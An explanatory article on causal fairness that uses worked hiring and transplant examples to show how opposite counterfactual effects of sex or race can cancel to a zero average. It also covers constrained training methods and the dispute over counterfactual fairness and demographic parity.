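# Why a zero average counterfactual effect does not ensure fairness for individuals

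## What a counterfactual effect is, and three ways it can be zero

A counterfactual test for discrimination compares the decision a person received with the decision the same person would have received with a different sex, race or other protected characteristic. The idea comes from law as much as from statistics. In 1996 a US federal appeals court asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, sex or age but otherwise unchanged. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2018) bases a statistical definition on that question. In 2020 the Supreme Court put the test more bluntly: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" (quoted in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025).

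When an employer, a bank or a piece of software makes decisions about thousands of people, the test gives an effect for each person, and analysts usually report the mean. A mean of zero does not show that each person was treated fairly, because an employer who favours some applicants for being men and others for being women can produce the same mean as an employer who ignores sex. Interpreting a mean of zero requires some terms from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with what would have happened otherwise.

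### Two decisions for one applicant

Suppose an employer is deciding whether to offer each applicant a job. The sensitive attribute A, whose influence on the decision is in question, is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man. The decision Y is 1 for an offer and 0 for a rejection. X is the applicant's measured characteristics, such as qualifications or the type of job sought.

Every applicant has two potential outcomes: Y(0), the decision they would receive as a woman, and Y(1), the decision they would receive as a man. The individual effect is Y(1) − Y(0). It equals +1 for someone who would get the offer only as a man, −1 for someone who would get it only as a woman, and 0 for everyone else.

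Real records never hold both decisions, but an invented data set can. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, made one up for 12 women and 12 men. Sorted by their two potential outcomes, the 24 applicants look like this:

| | Rejection as a man | Offer as a man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection as a woman | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Offer as a woman | 4 | 8 | 12 |
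| Total | 15 | 9 | 24 |

The four inner cells show the joint distribution of the potential outcomes, which is how often each pair of outcomes occurs in the same person. The average effect is the mean of the individual effects, here (1 − 4)/24 = −1/8. The totals alone give the same number, 9/24 − 12/24, because a mean of differences equals the difference of the means. Being a woman therefore helps on average in this population, but one woman lost an offer because she is a woman. The employer hired 5 of the 12 women and 5 of the 12 men, so the raw hiring rates reveal neither the average effect nor her loss.

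Between the single person and the whole population lies the subgroup effect, the average individual effect among people who share the same measured characteristics:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

where E stands for the mean. Half of the 24 applied for jobs with flexible hours, and for them τ is −1/12. For the other half it is −1/6.

### Pathways from sex to the decision

Sex can influence a decision by several routes, and people may object to some and accept others. A causal graph shows each route separately. It is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each variable it directly affects.

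*Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues, 2021) extends Nabi and Shpitser's example of a construction firm to physically demanding jobs in general. An applicant's sex A may directly affect the employer's decision Y (A → Y). Sex may also affect the number of children D, and the employer may react to that (A → D → Y). Sex affects physical strength M too, and the employer may select for strength (A → M → Y). Qualifications Q also affect the decision, but in this graph sex does not influence them.

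Someone has to judge whether a pathway is unfair, because statistics cannot determine this. Nabi and Shpitser count both the direct route and the route through children as unfair, since women's careers should not suffer because they bear children. They accept the route through strength for construction work, though the same reasoning would not justify a fitness test for accountants. Chikahara and colleagues also consider a narrower view on which only the direct route is unfair. Makhlouf and colleagues add the example of an employer who selects applicants based on whether they have a mechanical hobby. They class that route as unfair because the hobby is mostly a proxy for sex.

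Once the unfair pathways are fixed, the unfair effect is again a difference between two potential outcomes, but the attribute now changes along those pathways only. Statisticians call this a path-specific effect. Let h be the decision rule, and D(a) and M(a) the number of children and the strength a person would have with A = a. If the direct route and the route through children are unfair, then

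Y(0) = h(0, Q, D(0), M(0))

Y(1) = h(1, Q, D(1), M(0))

Strength keeps its female value in both lines, because its influence is legitimate.

Chikahara and colleagues illustrate this with made-up equations, D = A + U_D·Q and M = 3A + 0.5Q + U_M, where U_D and U_M are background factors specific to each person. If a woman has a qualification score of 4, one child and a strength score of 5, the equations imply U_D = 0.25 and U_M = 3, so as a man she would have had two children and a strength score of 8. Her Y(0) is the rule's decision on the inputs (A, Q, D, M) = (0, 4, 1, 5), and her Y(1) is its decision on (1, 4, 2, 5). If only the direct route were unfair, Y(1) would instead be the decision on (1, 4, 1, 5), and if all three routes were unfair, it would be the decision on (1, 4, 2, 8). Whether the rule has an unfair effect on her can therefore depend on which pathways are considered unfair.

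For a man, both potential outcomes use the strength he would have had as a woman, so neither is necessarily the decision he actually received.

### What it means to change someone's sex

These definitions change an applicant's sex within the causal model. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's method, which replaces whatever determines the applicant's sex, A, with the other value, keeps the person's background factors fixed, and recomputes everything that depends on A. To calculate a path-specific effect, one recomputes only along the unfair pathways. Neither calculation is the same as comparing a woman with a man who has the same CV, because her own CV might have been different had she been a man.

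Scholars disagree about whether it makes sense to imagine changing a person's sex or race. In their widely used textbook *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2020) want an intervention specified until no meaningful vagueness remains, and "had she been a man" is much vaguer than that. They hint at a solution for job discrimination when, discussing obesity, they note that what counts is the trait "as perceived by the employer". A researcher can change that perception by changing the application. In a well-known experiment that Mossé and colleagues describe, CVs with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than CVs with Black-sounding names. In *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, Suk and Lyu (2026) would stop treating sex as the cause and study components that somebody could change. For an SAT question about basketball, for example, they would study exposure to sport.

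A deeper objection is to the graph itself. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) argues that giving sex its own point in the graph rests on a mistaken theory of what sex is, and *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) warns that counterfactuals about race may need an incoherent theory of race. As Mossé and colleagues reconstruct the worry, norms about names, schooling and work partly make up such a category, so nobody can change the category while holding the rest fixed. They respond by treating race as a summary of lower-level features and stating openly which features change when race does.

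That answer shows that a reported zero applies only to the change the analyst specified, though it does not settle which features ought to change. For example, a name-swapping experiment that finds no effect has not tested for an effect that operates through children.

### Three requirements, from weak to strong

Suppose the pathways and the meaning of the change are settled, and let Y(0) and Y(1) be the resulting pair. "The attribute has no effect" can still mean three things:

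1. The average effect is zero: E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = 0.
2. Every subgroup effect is zero: τ(x) = 0 for every x that occurs in the population.
3. Every individual effect is zero: Y(1) = Y(0) for each person.

Each line implies the one above it. If every individual effect is zero, the mean effect in any subgroup is also zero. If every subgroup effect τ(x) is zero, the average effect is zero too, because it is the sum of the subgroup effects weighted by each subgroup's share of the population, Σ τ(x)·P(X = x).

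Neither implication holds in reverse. The average effect can be zero when the subgroup effects are not, for example when two equally large subgroups have effects of +0.2 and −0.2. Effects with opposite signs also occur in real data. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) studies COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use when deciding whether to detain defendants before trial, and estimates how women's scores would have changed had they been men. The estimated effect lies between 0.08 and 0.47 in one group of women with fewer prior charges, and between −0.41 and −0.02 in one group with more prior charges. Two other groups have ranges that include zero, and the ranges are too wide to determine the average across all four. But an analyst who looked only at the average would not see that scores rise in one group and fall in another.

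The gap between subgroups and individuals is easier to overlook, because splitting the data finely seems to protect individuals. Hernán and Robins use an invented family of 20 heart patients to show how little this can help. They list whether each patient would die with a transplant and without one. Ten would die if all had the transplant and ten if none did, so the average effect is zero. But the transplant would kill six of the patients and save six others.

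The book also records whether each family member is in critical condition. Of the eight who are not, the transplant kills two and saves two. Of the 12 who are, it kills four and saves four. The average effect is therefore zero in both subgroups, even though the transplant determines whether 12 of the 20 family members live or die.

The strictness of the subgroup requirement depends on what X contains. If X included everything that bears on the decision, all members of a subgroup would have the same individual effect, so the subgroup requirement would be equivalent to requiring a zero effect for every individual. If X includes only a few characteristics, the subgroup requirement may be little stricter than requiring a zero average effect across the whole population.

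### Estimating averages from one decision per person

Calculating an individual effect requires both potential outcomes, but a personnel file records at most one of them. A larger sample does not help, because each new applicant's file is also missing at least one outcome. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it exactly. Individual effects are generally not identified.

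Averages often are, because other people can stand in for the missing half. In the family of 20, suppose that 13 had the transplant and seven of them died, while three of the seven others died. The raw death rates are 54 and 43 percent, which makes the operation look harmful. But doctors had operated on nine of the 12 critical patients and on only four of the eight others. Among critical patients the death rate is two thirds with the operation and two thirds without, and among the others it is one quarter either way. Applying those rates to all 20 gives 8 × 1/4 + 12 × 2/3 = 10 deaths in both cases, and so the correct average effect of zero. In general,

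E[Y(a)] = Σ P(Y = 1 | A = a, X = x) · P(X = x)

with the sum running over all values x.

The formula gives the right answer only under certain assumptions, the most important being that there are no unmeasured common causes. For hiring, this means that women with characteristics x would, as men, have had the same hiring rate as the actual men with characteristics x. Hernán and Robins stress that no data can confirm this, because it involves outcomes that nobody observed. Nabi and Shpitser point out that sex is at least assigned at random at conception. But path-specific effects also require that no unrecorded factor influence both the decision and a variable on the causal path to it. Unrecorded poor health would violate this assumption if it lowered strength and also made interviewers less willing to hire.

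There must also be both men and women at every x. If no woman in the records has a top qualification score, analysts have nobody to compare the top-scoring men with. They can at least look for such gaps. They must also assume that the decision about one applicant does not depend on another's sex, which looks doubtful when many people compete for one vacancy.

Path-specific effects can also be identified only if the graph meets a certain condition. Suppose having children also affected strength. The number of children would then lie on an unfair path that leads directly to the decision and on a fair path that goes through strength. Defining the unfair effect would require the number of children to take its male value on one path and its female value on the other, so even the average unfair effect would not be identified.

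Without the sum, the same formula gives the effect for a subgroup, τ(x), which is the hiring rate of men with characteristics x minus that of women with characteristics x. This works as long as sex does not influence X, as with qualifications in the graph above. Chikahara and colleagues explain that when x includes the number of children, which sex does influence, the estimate depends on how the number a person would have as a woman is related to the number the same person would have as a man, and nobody observes both.

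For the same reason, an analyst cannot recover the joint distribution of the two decisions. From records of the 24 applicants, the analyst could at best recover the totals, 12 offers as women and 9 as men, but not the 4 and the 1 inside the table. The problem is starker in the transplant family. If the operation had made no difference to anyone, the same ten people would have died and the same ten survived with or without it. The hospital's records would still be identical to those of the family in which it made the difference for 12 people.

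## How opposite effects add up to zero

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs with one employer. There are two types of applicant, say those who want full-time work and those who want part-time work, with 250 men and 250 women of each type. The employer's hiring rule accepts the following shares:

| | Men | Women | Effect of being a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 50% | 10% | +0.4 |
| Type 2 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
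| Everyone | 40% | 20% | +0.2 |

Assume that sex affects the decision only directly, that this direct effect is unfair, and that men and women of the same type are otherwise comparable. The last column then shows τ(x) for each type. The average effect is (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2, and all of it comes from type 1.

The employer could fix this by accepting 30 percent of applicants, regardless of sex or type. It would still make 300 offers, 150 to each type, and sex would have no effect in either type. But a training method based only on the average effect will usually produce a different rule.

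### Training a rule to have a zero average effect

The method of Nabi and Shpitser starts from past records, a causal graph and a decision about which pathways are unfair. Ordinary training by maximum likelihood chooses the model parameters that make the recorded data most probable. Nabi and Shpitser add a condition on the average unfair effect:

maximise L(data; α) subject to ε₁ ≤ g ≤ ε₂

Here α stands for the parameters, L for the likelihood, g for the estimated average unfair effect, and ε₁ and ε₂ for the limits the user will tolerate on that effect. Setting both limits to zero removes the average effect. The result is called a "fair world", a probability distribution that stays as close as possible to the real one while keeping the average unfair effect within the limits.

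But new applicants come from the real world. If training has altered the model of some characteristic, such as the number of children, Nabi and Shpitser average the prediction over the fair-world model's distribution of values for such a person, instead of using the applicant's own value. This discards information, which they regard as unavoidable because using all of it made the original predictions discriminatory.

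"Fair Inference on Outcomes" tests its method by predicting reoffending among defendants whom courts had assessed with COMPAS. It counts the direct route from race as unfair and the route through prior convictions as fair. In the unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3 through the direct route. Constraining this multiple to between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8 to 66.4 percent. Leaving race out of the model instead lowered it to 64.0 percent.

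A model that never uses race has no direct effect on anyone. A constrained model only needs the effects to average out to roughly nothing, so it has more freedom to fit the data. How much freedom depends on the form of the model. Nabi and Shpitser point out that in a linear regression such as

Y = w₀ + w₁A + w₂M + w₃C

where M is a characteristic on a causal path and C a background characteristic, the direct effect is w₁. It is the same for everyone, so forcing the average to zero means dropping A from the equation, and nobody is left with a direct effect. But for COMPAS they used a large collection of decision trees, in which the effect of race can vary with age or criminal record. With a model like that, as Chikahara and colleagues object, the unfair effect may be strongly positive for some people and strongly negative for others while the mean is zero.

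### What the constraint does to each type

In *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, Nabi and Benkeser (2024) worked out the rule that such a constraint produces given plenty of data and a fully flexible model. Their result for squared error takes only a few steps to derive in the hiring example.

Let ψ₀(a, x) be the original acceptance rate for applicants of sex a and type x, and ψ(a, x) the new rate. The new rates should bring the average effect to zero while keeping the mean squared difference between ψ and ψ₀ as small as possible.

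The average effect of the new rule can be written as a weighted mean over the actual applicants. If p(x) is the share of men among applicants of type x, each man gets the weight D = 1/p(x) and each woman gets D = −1/(1 − p(x)). The average effect is then E[D·ψ(A, X)], because the weights scale up the men of each type to represent everyone of that type, and do the same for the women with a minus sign.

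Next, add the constraint to the squared difference with a multiplier λ, and minimise

E[(ψ − ψ₀)²] + λ·E[D·ψ]

Setting the derivative to zero for each combination of sex and type gives 2(ψ − ψ₀) + λD = 0, so ψ = ψ₀ − (λ/2)D. This is a simple case of a theorem in *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models* (Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues, 2024), which also covers many other error measures and fairness constraints.

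Last, choose λ so that the constraint holds. If Θ is the average effect of the original rule, the new average effect is Θ − (λ/2)·E[D²]. This is zero when λ/2 = Θ/E[D²], and the new rule is

ψ*(a, x) = ψ₀(a, x) − Θ·D/E[D²]

In the example, half the applicants of each type are men, so D is 2 for men and −2 for women, and E[D²] is 4. With Θ = 0.2, every man's chance falls by 0.2 × 2/4 = 0.1 and every woman's rises by 0.1, whatever their type:

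| | Men | Women | Effect of being a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 40% | 20% | +0.2 |
| Type 2 | 20% | 40% | −0.2 |
| Everyone | 30% | 30% | 0 |

The average effect is now zero. Women of type 1 are still half as likely as men of type 1 to get an offer. Men of type 2, whom the old rule treated the same as women of type 2, are now half as likely as those women to get one.

When the sexes are balanced in every subgroup, each subgroup effect becomes τ(x) − Θ. The constraint shifts all the effects by the same amount so that they centre on zero, but the distance between them stays at 0.4. This redistributes the unfairness, but the mean absolute subgroup effect, which averages the size of the effects over the population and ignores their sign, stays at 0.2.

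Accepting 30 percent of everybody would also have a zero average effect, but training does not arrive at that solution because squared error penalises one large change more than two changes of half the size. That solution would shift the rates in type 1 by 0.2 and leave type 2 alone, for a mean squared change of 0.02. Shifting everyone's rate by 0.1 gives a mean squared change of only 0.01, so training also changes the rates in type 2, which needed no correction. A simpler model would have been fairer to these applicants. A linear regression on sex and type, with no interaction term, has to drop sex to meet the constraint, and it then predicts 30 percent for everyone.

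The same pattern appears when log loss replaces squared error as the error measure. Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, and for yes-or-no decisions, minimising it is equivalent to maximising the likelihood. Nabi and Benkeser show that under log loss the shift also depends on the new acceptance rate, so rates close to 0 or 1 move less than rates near one half. For the 1,000 applicants, this gives acceptance rates of about 38 percent for type 1 men, 17 percent for type 1 women, 21 percent for type 2 men and 42 percent for type 2 women. The subgroup effects are +0.21 and −0.21, so their mean absolute size has gone up slightly.

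These calculations assume that the trained rule uses an applicant's sex. Some versions of Nabi and Shpitser's method average over sex when making predictions, so the resulting rule cannot treat men and women of the same type differently. But those versions also average over characteristics such as physical strength, which an employer may have good reason to consider. A 2026 analysis found that rules that do use sex tend to have offsetting effects when they are optimised under a limit on the average alone.

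### When one sex is rare in a subgroup

If the share of men differs between subgroups, the shift differs too. Subtracting the women's new rate from the men's gives

τ*(x) = τ(x) − Θ·w(x)/E[w(X)], where w(x) = 1/(p(x)(1 − p(x)))

The weight w(x) is the sum of 1/p(x) for the men and 1/(1 − p(x)) for the women. It is 4 when a subgroup is half men, about 11 when either sex makes up 10 percent of the subgroup, and larger when the imbalance is greater.

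Suppose type 2 consists of 50 men and 450 women, and nothing else about the original rule changes. The average effect is still 0.2, because the two types are still the same size. But the trained rule looks quite different:

| | Men | Women | Effect of being a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 44.7% | 15.3% | +0.29 |
| Type 2 | 3.5% | 32.9% | −0.29 |

The 50 type 2 men's chance of an offer has fallen from 30 percent to almost zero, although the original rule gave them no advantage. The type 1 women have gained only about five percentage points. The mean absolute subgroup effect has risen from 0.2 to 0.29, so by that measure the "fair" rule is worse than the rule it replaced.

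The 50 men lose so much because lowering their acceptance rate reduces the average effect a lot while changing few predictions. The average effect depends on the rate at which all 500 people of type 2 would be accepted as men, and that rate comes only from the 50 actual men. Cutting their rate by ten points lowers the average effect as much as cutting the rate of the 250 men of type 1 by ten points, but it changes the predictions for a fifth as many people. If type 2 had only 25 men, the squared-error formula would give them an acceptance rate of about −2 percent, so it could not serve as a hiring rule. Log loss avoids this because it keeps every rate between 0 and 100 percent.

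Opposite effects can appear even when the original effect is identical for everyone. In an example from Nabi and Benkeser, one group's predicted outcome is 0.75 higher than the other's at every value of a background characteristic x. The advantaged group makes up 12 percent of the people at the low end of x and 88 percent at the high end. Their formula leaves this group with an advantage of about 0.22 in the middle of x, where the groups are balanced, and a disadvantage of about 0.52 at both ends.

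Nabi and Benkeser compare this with simply predicting for everyone as if they belonged to the disadvantaged group. That would eliminate the effect for every person, but they call it suboptimal because it lowers predictions overall and fits the data worse. A better way to eliminate the effect at every x is to give everyone with the same x the average prediction for that x. The mean squared change is then about 0.107, against 0.100 for their optimal rule, so in this case the rule with opposite effects is only slightly more accurate.

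The constraint on the average removes every subgroup effect only if the original effects are proportional to w(x). With balanced sexes, this requires the original effect to be the same in every subgroup.

If some routes are fair, the correction also depends on characteristics along those routes. In the construction job, where strength is a legitimate criterion, a man's weight D is 1/p(x) multiplied by the ratio of how common his level of strength is among comparable women to how common it is among comparable men. Men whose strength is more typical of women therefore take the largest cuts. Nabi and Benkeser acknowledge that the correction will affect some groups heavily and others barely, and suggest that constraints on each subgroup may sometimes be more suitable.

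### Opposite effects inside a subgroup

In all these examples, the positive and negative effects occur in different subgroups, so comparing men and women type by type can reveal them. Effects can also cancel among people whose records look the same, as they did among the 20 heart patients. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives an even simpler case, in which two independent tosses of a fair coin determine each person's two potential outcomes. The average effect is zero, but replacing the first treatment with the second would harm one person in four.

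Something similar could happen in type 2 under the original rule, which gave men and women each a 30 percent chance. Suppose the employer accepts men in the top 30 percent for references and women in the top 30 percent for test scores, and that references and scores are unrelated. Then 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 percent of applicants have strong references but weaker scores, and would get an offer only if they were men. Another 21 percent have strong scores but weaker references, and would get an offer only if they were women. Sex decides the outcome for 210 of the 500 people, yet τ is zero for the type as a whole.

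An employer who used the same criterion for both sexes would produce identical acceptance rates without any applicant's sex changing the decision. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) note in *Path-specific harm decomposition* that a subgroup effect is still only a comparison of two means. Acceptance rates can put bounds on the number of applicants whose sex changes the decision, but they rarely determine it exactly.

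Better records can allow subgroup comparisons to detect this kind of cancellation. If the analyst in the example also had references and test scores, applicants with strong references and weaker scores would form a subgroup with an effect of +1, and those with the opposite profile would form one with an effect of −1. In Kallus's example, only the coin tosses matter, so no characteristic recorded beforehand would help.

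Some hiring software involves chance. Suppose a program accepts 30 percent of type 2 by drawing a random number for each applicant. Chikahara and colleagues treat such a number as an input to the decision, alongside the applicant's characteristics. If the program would use the same number and cut-off whatever the applicant's sex, sex makes no difference to anyone in type 2. If it would draw a new, independent number for the other sex, 42 percent of type 2 would get a different decision, even though the acceptance rates are again identical.

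A zero can also come from pathways that offset each other within one person. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a treatment's direct effect harms half the population and its indirect effect offsets the harm. For the other half, the indirect effect is harmful and the direct effect offsets it. The total effect is zero for every individual. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) looked for offsetting pathways in AI models that score CVs. In 6 of 120 tests, the direct and indirect effects of sex or race had opposite signs and the total was close to zero. The analyst has to separate the fair pathways from the unfair ones before calculating the effect. Dividing applicants into finer subgroups does not solve the problem, since both effects may be present in the same person.

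### When effects cannot cancel

Effects can cancel out only if some are positive and others are negative. If τ(x) is zero or positive in every subgroup, the average effect is a sum of terms that are zero or positive, so it can be zero only if every term is zero. The same holds if τ(x) is zero or negative in every subgroup. The same reasoning applies to individuals. If nobody would get a worse decision as a man than as a woman, an average effect of zero means that nobody would get a better one either.

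The version for individuals is much stronger than the version for subgroups. In the example with references and test scores, τ is zero for type 2 and positive for type 1, so no subgroup effect is negative, but many type 2 applicants would still lose an offer by being men. An analyst can estimate the signs of subgroup effects from records of past decisions, but has to know how the rule works to determine the signs of individual effects. For example, if a program adds a fixed number of points to every man's score and then applies a single cut-off, being a man can never make anyone lose an offer through the direct route.

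A large experiment suggests that it is reasonable to assume discrimination always favours the same group for race in US hiring, but not for sex. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications, with randomly assigned names and other characteristics, to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. On average, employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names. The size of the gap varied between companies, but the data were consistent with every company either favouring white names or treating both alike.

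The average gap between the sexes was close to zero, but the gap varied even more between companies than the racial gap did, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points against 1.9. The gaps were spread roughly evenly on both sides of zero. Clothing shops tended to favour women, and wholesalers of durable goods tended to favour men. But with a strict limit on false alarms, Kline and colleagues could identify only one company that discriminated against men and none that discriminated against women.

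Effects along different pathways can also have opposite signs. When the data do not identify the unfair effect, Nabi and Shpitser suggest constraining a broader effect that includes other pathways. They warn that this limits discrimination only if the broader effect is at least as large as the unfair one, which they expect only when the effects along all these pathways have the same sign.

Finally, the condition must hold for the rule in use. The employer's original rule met it for subgroups, with effects of +0.4 and 0, so a zero average for that rule would have meant no effect in either subgroup. The rule trained on the same decisions has effects of +0.2 and −0.2. Evidence that the old decisions never favoured women therefore does not show that a model trained on them under an average constraint never favours women.

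## Deciding which kind of zero fairness requires

The trained rule for the 1,000 applicants has an effect of +0.2 in type 1, −0.2 in type 2 and zero on average. It is fair by one published definition and unfair by several others. The definitions differ on which pathways count and whether the effect must be zero for the population, for each subgroup or for each person.

### The criteria and their levels

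The trained rule satisfies the definition of fairness that Nabi and Shpitser built into their training method. That definition limits only the average unfair effect over the whole population.

Kusner and colleagues wanted a guarantee for each person. They call a rule counterfactually fair if

P(Y(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Y(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every decision y, every set of characteristics x and all values a and a′ of the sensitive attribute. Take the women with characteristics x. The left side gives the chance of each decision for them as women, and the right side gives the chance of the same decision for the same women had they been men. All pathways count, including those an employer might defend.

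The formula compares two distributions among people who have the same recorded characteristics, although Kusner and colleagues describe it as an individual-level definition. Like the subgroup requirement, it is only as strict as X is detailed. For example, if X holds only the job type, the employer who judges type 2 men on references and type 2 women on test scores satisfies the equation for type 2, even though sex decides the outcome for 42 percent of those applicants.

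An appendix to the same paper gives a stricter version, in which Y(a) and Y(a′) must be equal with probability 1, so the effect is zero for practically every individual. Kusner and colleagues prefer the weaker version, partly because they are unsure whether a program that draws a fresh random number for each sex treats anyone unfairly. The two versions agree for the rules they train, because those rules use only background factors and characteristics that the sensitive attribute does not influence.

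Counting every pathway is often too strict. In the 1970s the University of California, Berkeley, rejected female applicants more often than male ones because women applied more often to departments with low admission rates. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, regard the effect of sex on admission through department choice as fair. They define a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had the sensitive attribute differed only along the unfair pathways. Kusner and colleagues had sketched a similar definition using the same example. They could accept the effect of department choice only by treating the choice as the applicant's own, whatever cultural pressures influenced it.

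Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, showed that most of these definitions are special cases of one formula:

effect = P(Y(1) = 1 | o) − P(Y(0) = 1 | o)

The analyst chooses the pathways along which Y(1) and Y(0) differ and the facts, o, that pick out the people concerned. If the analyst chooses the unfair pathways and leaves o empty, the formula gives Nabi and Shpitser's average. It gives counterfactual fairness if the analyst chooses all pathways and includes a person's sex and every measured characteristic in o.

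| Criterion | Pathways that count | Where the effect must be zero |
|---|---|---|
| Nabi and Shpitser | Unfair ones | Whole population |
| Kusner and colleagues, main version | All | Each group with the same sex and measured characteristics |
| Kusner and colleagues, strict version | All | Each person |
| Chiappa and Gillam | Unfair ones | Each person |
| Wu and colleagues | Analyst's choice | Analyst's choice |

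Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, order their measures from broadest to narrowest: the whole population, people of one sex, people who share a background characteristic such as age, people who share a larger set of measured characteristics, and a single person. They call one measure more powerful than another if a zero on the first guarantees a zero on the second in every causal model under consideration. Under their standard assumptions, each narrower level is more powerful than the one before it.

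They illustrate this with an invented startup that disadvantages younger women and older men. A younger woman's chance of a job is 20 percentage points lower than it would be if she were a man, and an older man's is 20 points lower than it would be if he were a woman. Half the applicants are young, so the average direct effect is zero. But the average is not zero within each sex, because the female applicants tend to be younger and the male applicants older. On average, applicants of each sex would have a 3.6-point higher chance of a job if they were the other sex. Within each age group, the difference is the full 20 points.

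A zero effect in a single subgroup can also mislead. Plečko and Bareinboim's second startup discriminates against all women except the most highly educated, with an average direct effect of 9.2 points. In court, the company says it is mostly concerned with highly educated applicants, for whom the effect is zero. The requirement has to cover every subgroup, not just the ones the employer chooses to discuss.

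### Equal characteristics do not make the same person

Comparing men and women with equal characteristics works when sex does not influence those characteristics, as with job type in the hiring example. Kusner and colleagues show that it can fail when sex does influence them. Suppose a test score is X = A + U, where U is ability and A is 1 for men and 0 for women, perhaps because men get better coaching. If a woman and a man both score 4, her ability is 4 and his is 3.

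One rule might rank people by ability and another by score. Ranking by ability puts the woman above the man although their scores are equal, so an analyst who compares people with equal scores will find an effect of sex, even though neither person's rank would have changed with their sex. Ranking by score treats the two alike, so the same analyst will find no effect. But the woman would have scored 5 as a man, so her rank under this rule does depend on her sex. The analyst finds an effect only under the counterfactually fair rule because the comparison is between the woman and a different person with less ability.

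An employer who wants to rank by ability has to calculate it as X − A, which requires knowing the applicant's sex. Kusner and colleagues make the same point about car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer who uses only the car's colour overcharges that group. If the relationships are linear, an insurer who uses both colour and race can subtract the part of the preference that comes from race, so that race has no effect on anybody's price.

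### The dispute over equal acceptance rates

The trained rule accepts 30 percent of men and 30 percent of women. Computer scientists call this equality demographic parity, and it is usually considered a crude test. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness amounts to the same thing. If it did, much of the case against averages would fail.

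They first prove that a counterfactually fair rule has equal acceptance rates. If the equation above holds for women at every x, averaging over x shows that women's overall acceptance rate would be the same if they were men. If sex is also unrelated to people's background factors, that rate equals men's actual rate. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) derives the same result for a model of the Berkeley case without unmeasured common causes. Under that assumption, unequal rates are enough to refute counterfactual fairness.

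In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), one of the four who proposed counterfactual fairness, accepts this only for the simplest causal graphs. Silva points out that the claim fails when the sensitive attribute is associated with something it does not cause. For example, if Plečko and Bareinboim's first startup hired purely by age, sex would have no effect on anyone, but the acceptance rates would differ because the men are older.

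The converse matters more to someone who has found a zero average effect. Rosenblatt and Witter prove that any rule with equal acceptance rates "can be trivially modified" to be counterfactually fair. They take the rule's output, treat it as the applicant's background factor U, and define a new rule that returns U. Since the output is unrelated to sex, so is U, and in the resulting causal model changing someone's sex doesn't change the new rule's decision.

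Silva's objection is that calling a number a background factor does not make it a cause of anything. The counterexample uses a test score again. Let X₀ be the score a person would get as a woman and X₁ the score the same person would get as a man. Both follow a bell curve, with means μ₀ and μ₁ and standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, and the correlation between them is ρ. An employer standardises each score within the applicant's own sex:

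Z = (X − μ_A)/σ_A

Z has the same distribution for men and women, so any cut-off on Z gives equal acceptance rates. But if a woman has Z = z, the standardised score she would have had as a man follows a normal distribution with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². That score is certain to equal z only if ρ = 1.

Suppose the employer accepts the top 30 percent of each sex, those with Z above 0.52. A woman with Z = 1 gets an offer. If ρ = 1, she would also have got one as a man. If ρ = 0.5, her score as a man would have averaged 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.87, so she would have had about an even chance of rejection. If ρ = 0, her standing among women is unrelated to what her standing among men would have been. This case is mathematically the same as that of the employer who uses references for one sex and test scores for the other.

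Nobody sees both of a person's scores, so no data can reveal ρ. Kusner and colleagues assume that ρ is 1 when they write X = A + U, because the same U appears in both worlds. Silva notes that no experiment could distinguish this model from one in which each person has a separate U for each sex. Equal rates imply counterfactual fairness only under an assumption of this kind.

Rosenblatt and Witter's theorem is correct as stated, but they say that they choose the causal model and that the result need not hold when the model is given. An analyst cannot choose the causal structure behind an employer's applicants, so the theorem does not make equal acceptance rates evidence that individuals were treated alike. It does show a weakness in the stricter criterion, since an analyst who is free to choose the causal model can certify almost any rule with equal rates.

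Rosenblatt and Witter also report an experiment on law student data in which two simple methods of equalising predictions outperformed three existing methods for counterfactual fairness. Silva finds the comparison puzzling because one of the three, as Rosenblatt and Witter implemented it, only leaves out race and sex. Kusner and colleagues had proposed counterfactual fairness as an alternative to leaving out such attributes.

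### For and against the average

The best reason to use the average is that it needs fewer assumptions. A researcher who randomly assigns names to job applications can estimate the average effect of the name without knowing anything like ρ. Kusner and colleagues concede that the structural equations behind individual counterfactuals generally can't be falsified, even with experimental data on every variable. Wu and colleagues add that conditioning on individuals' details creates new cases in which the data do not identify the effect.

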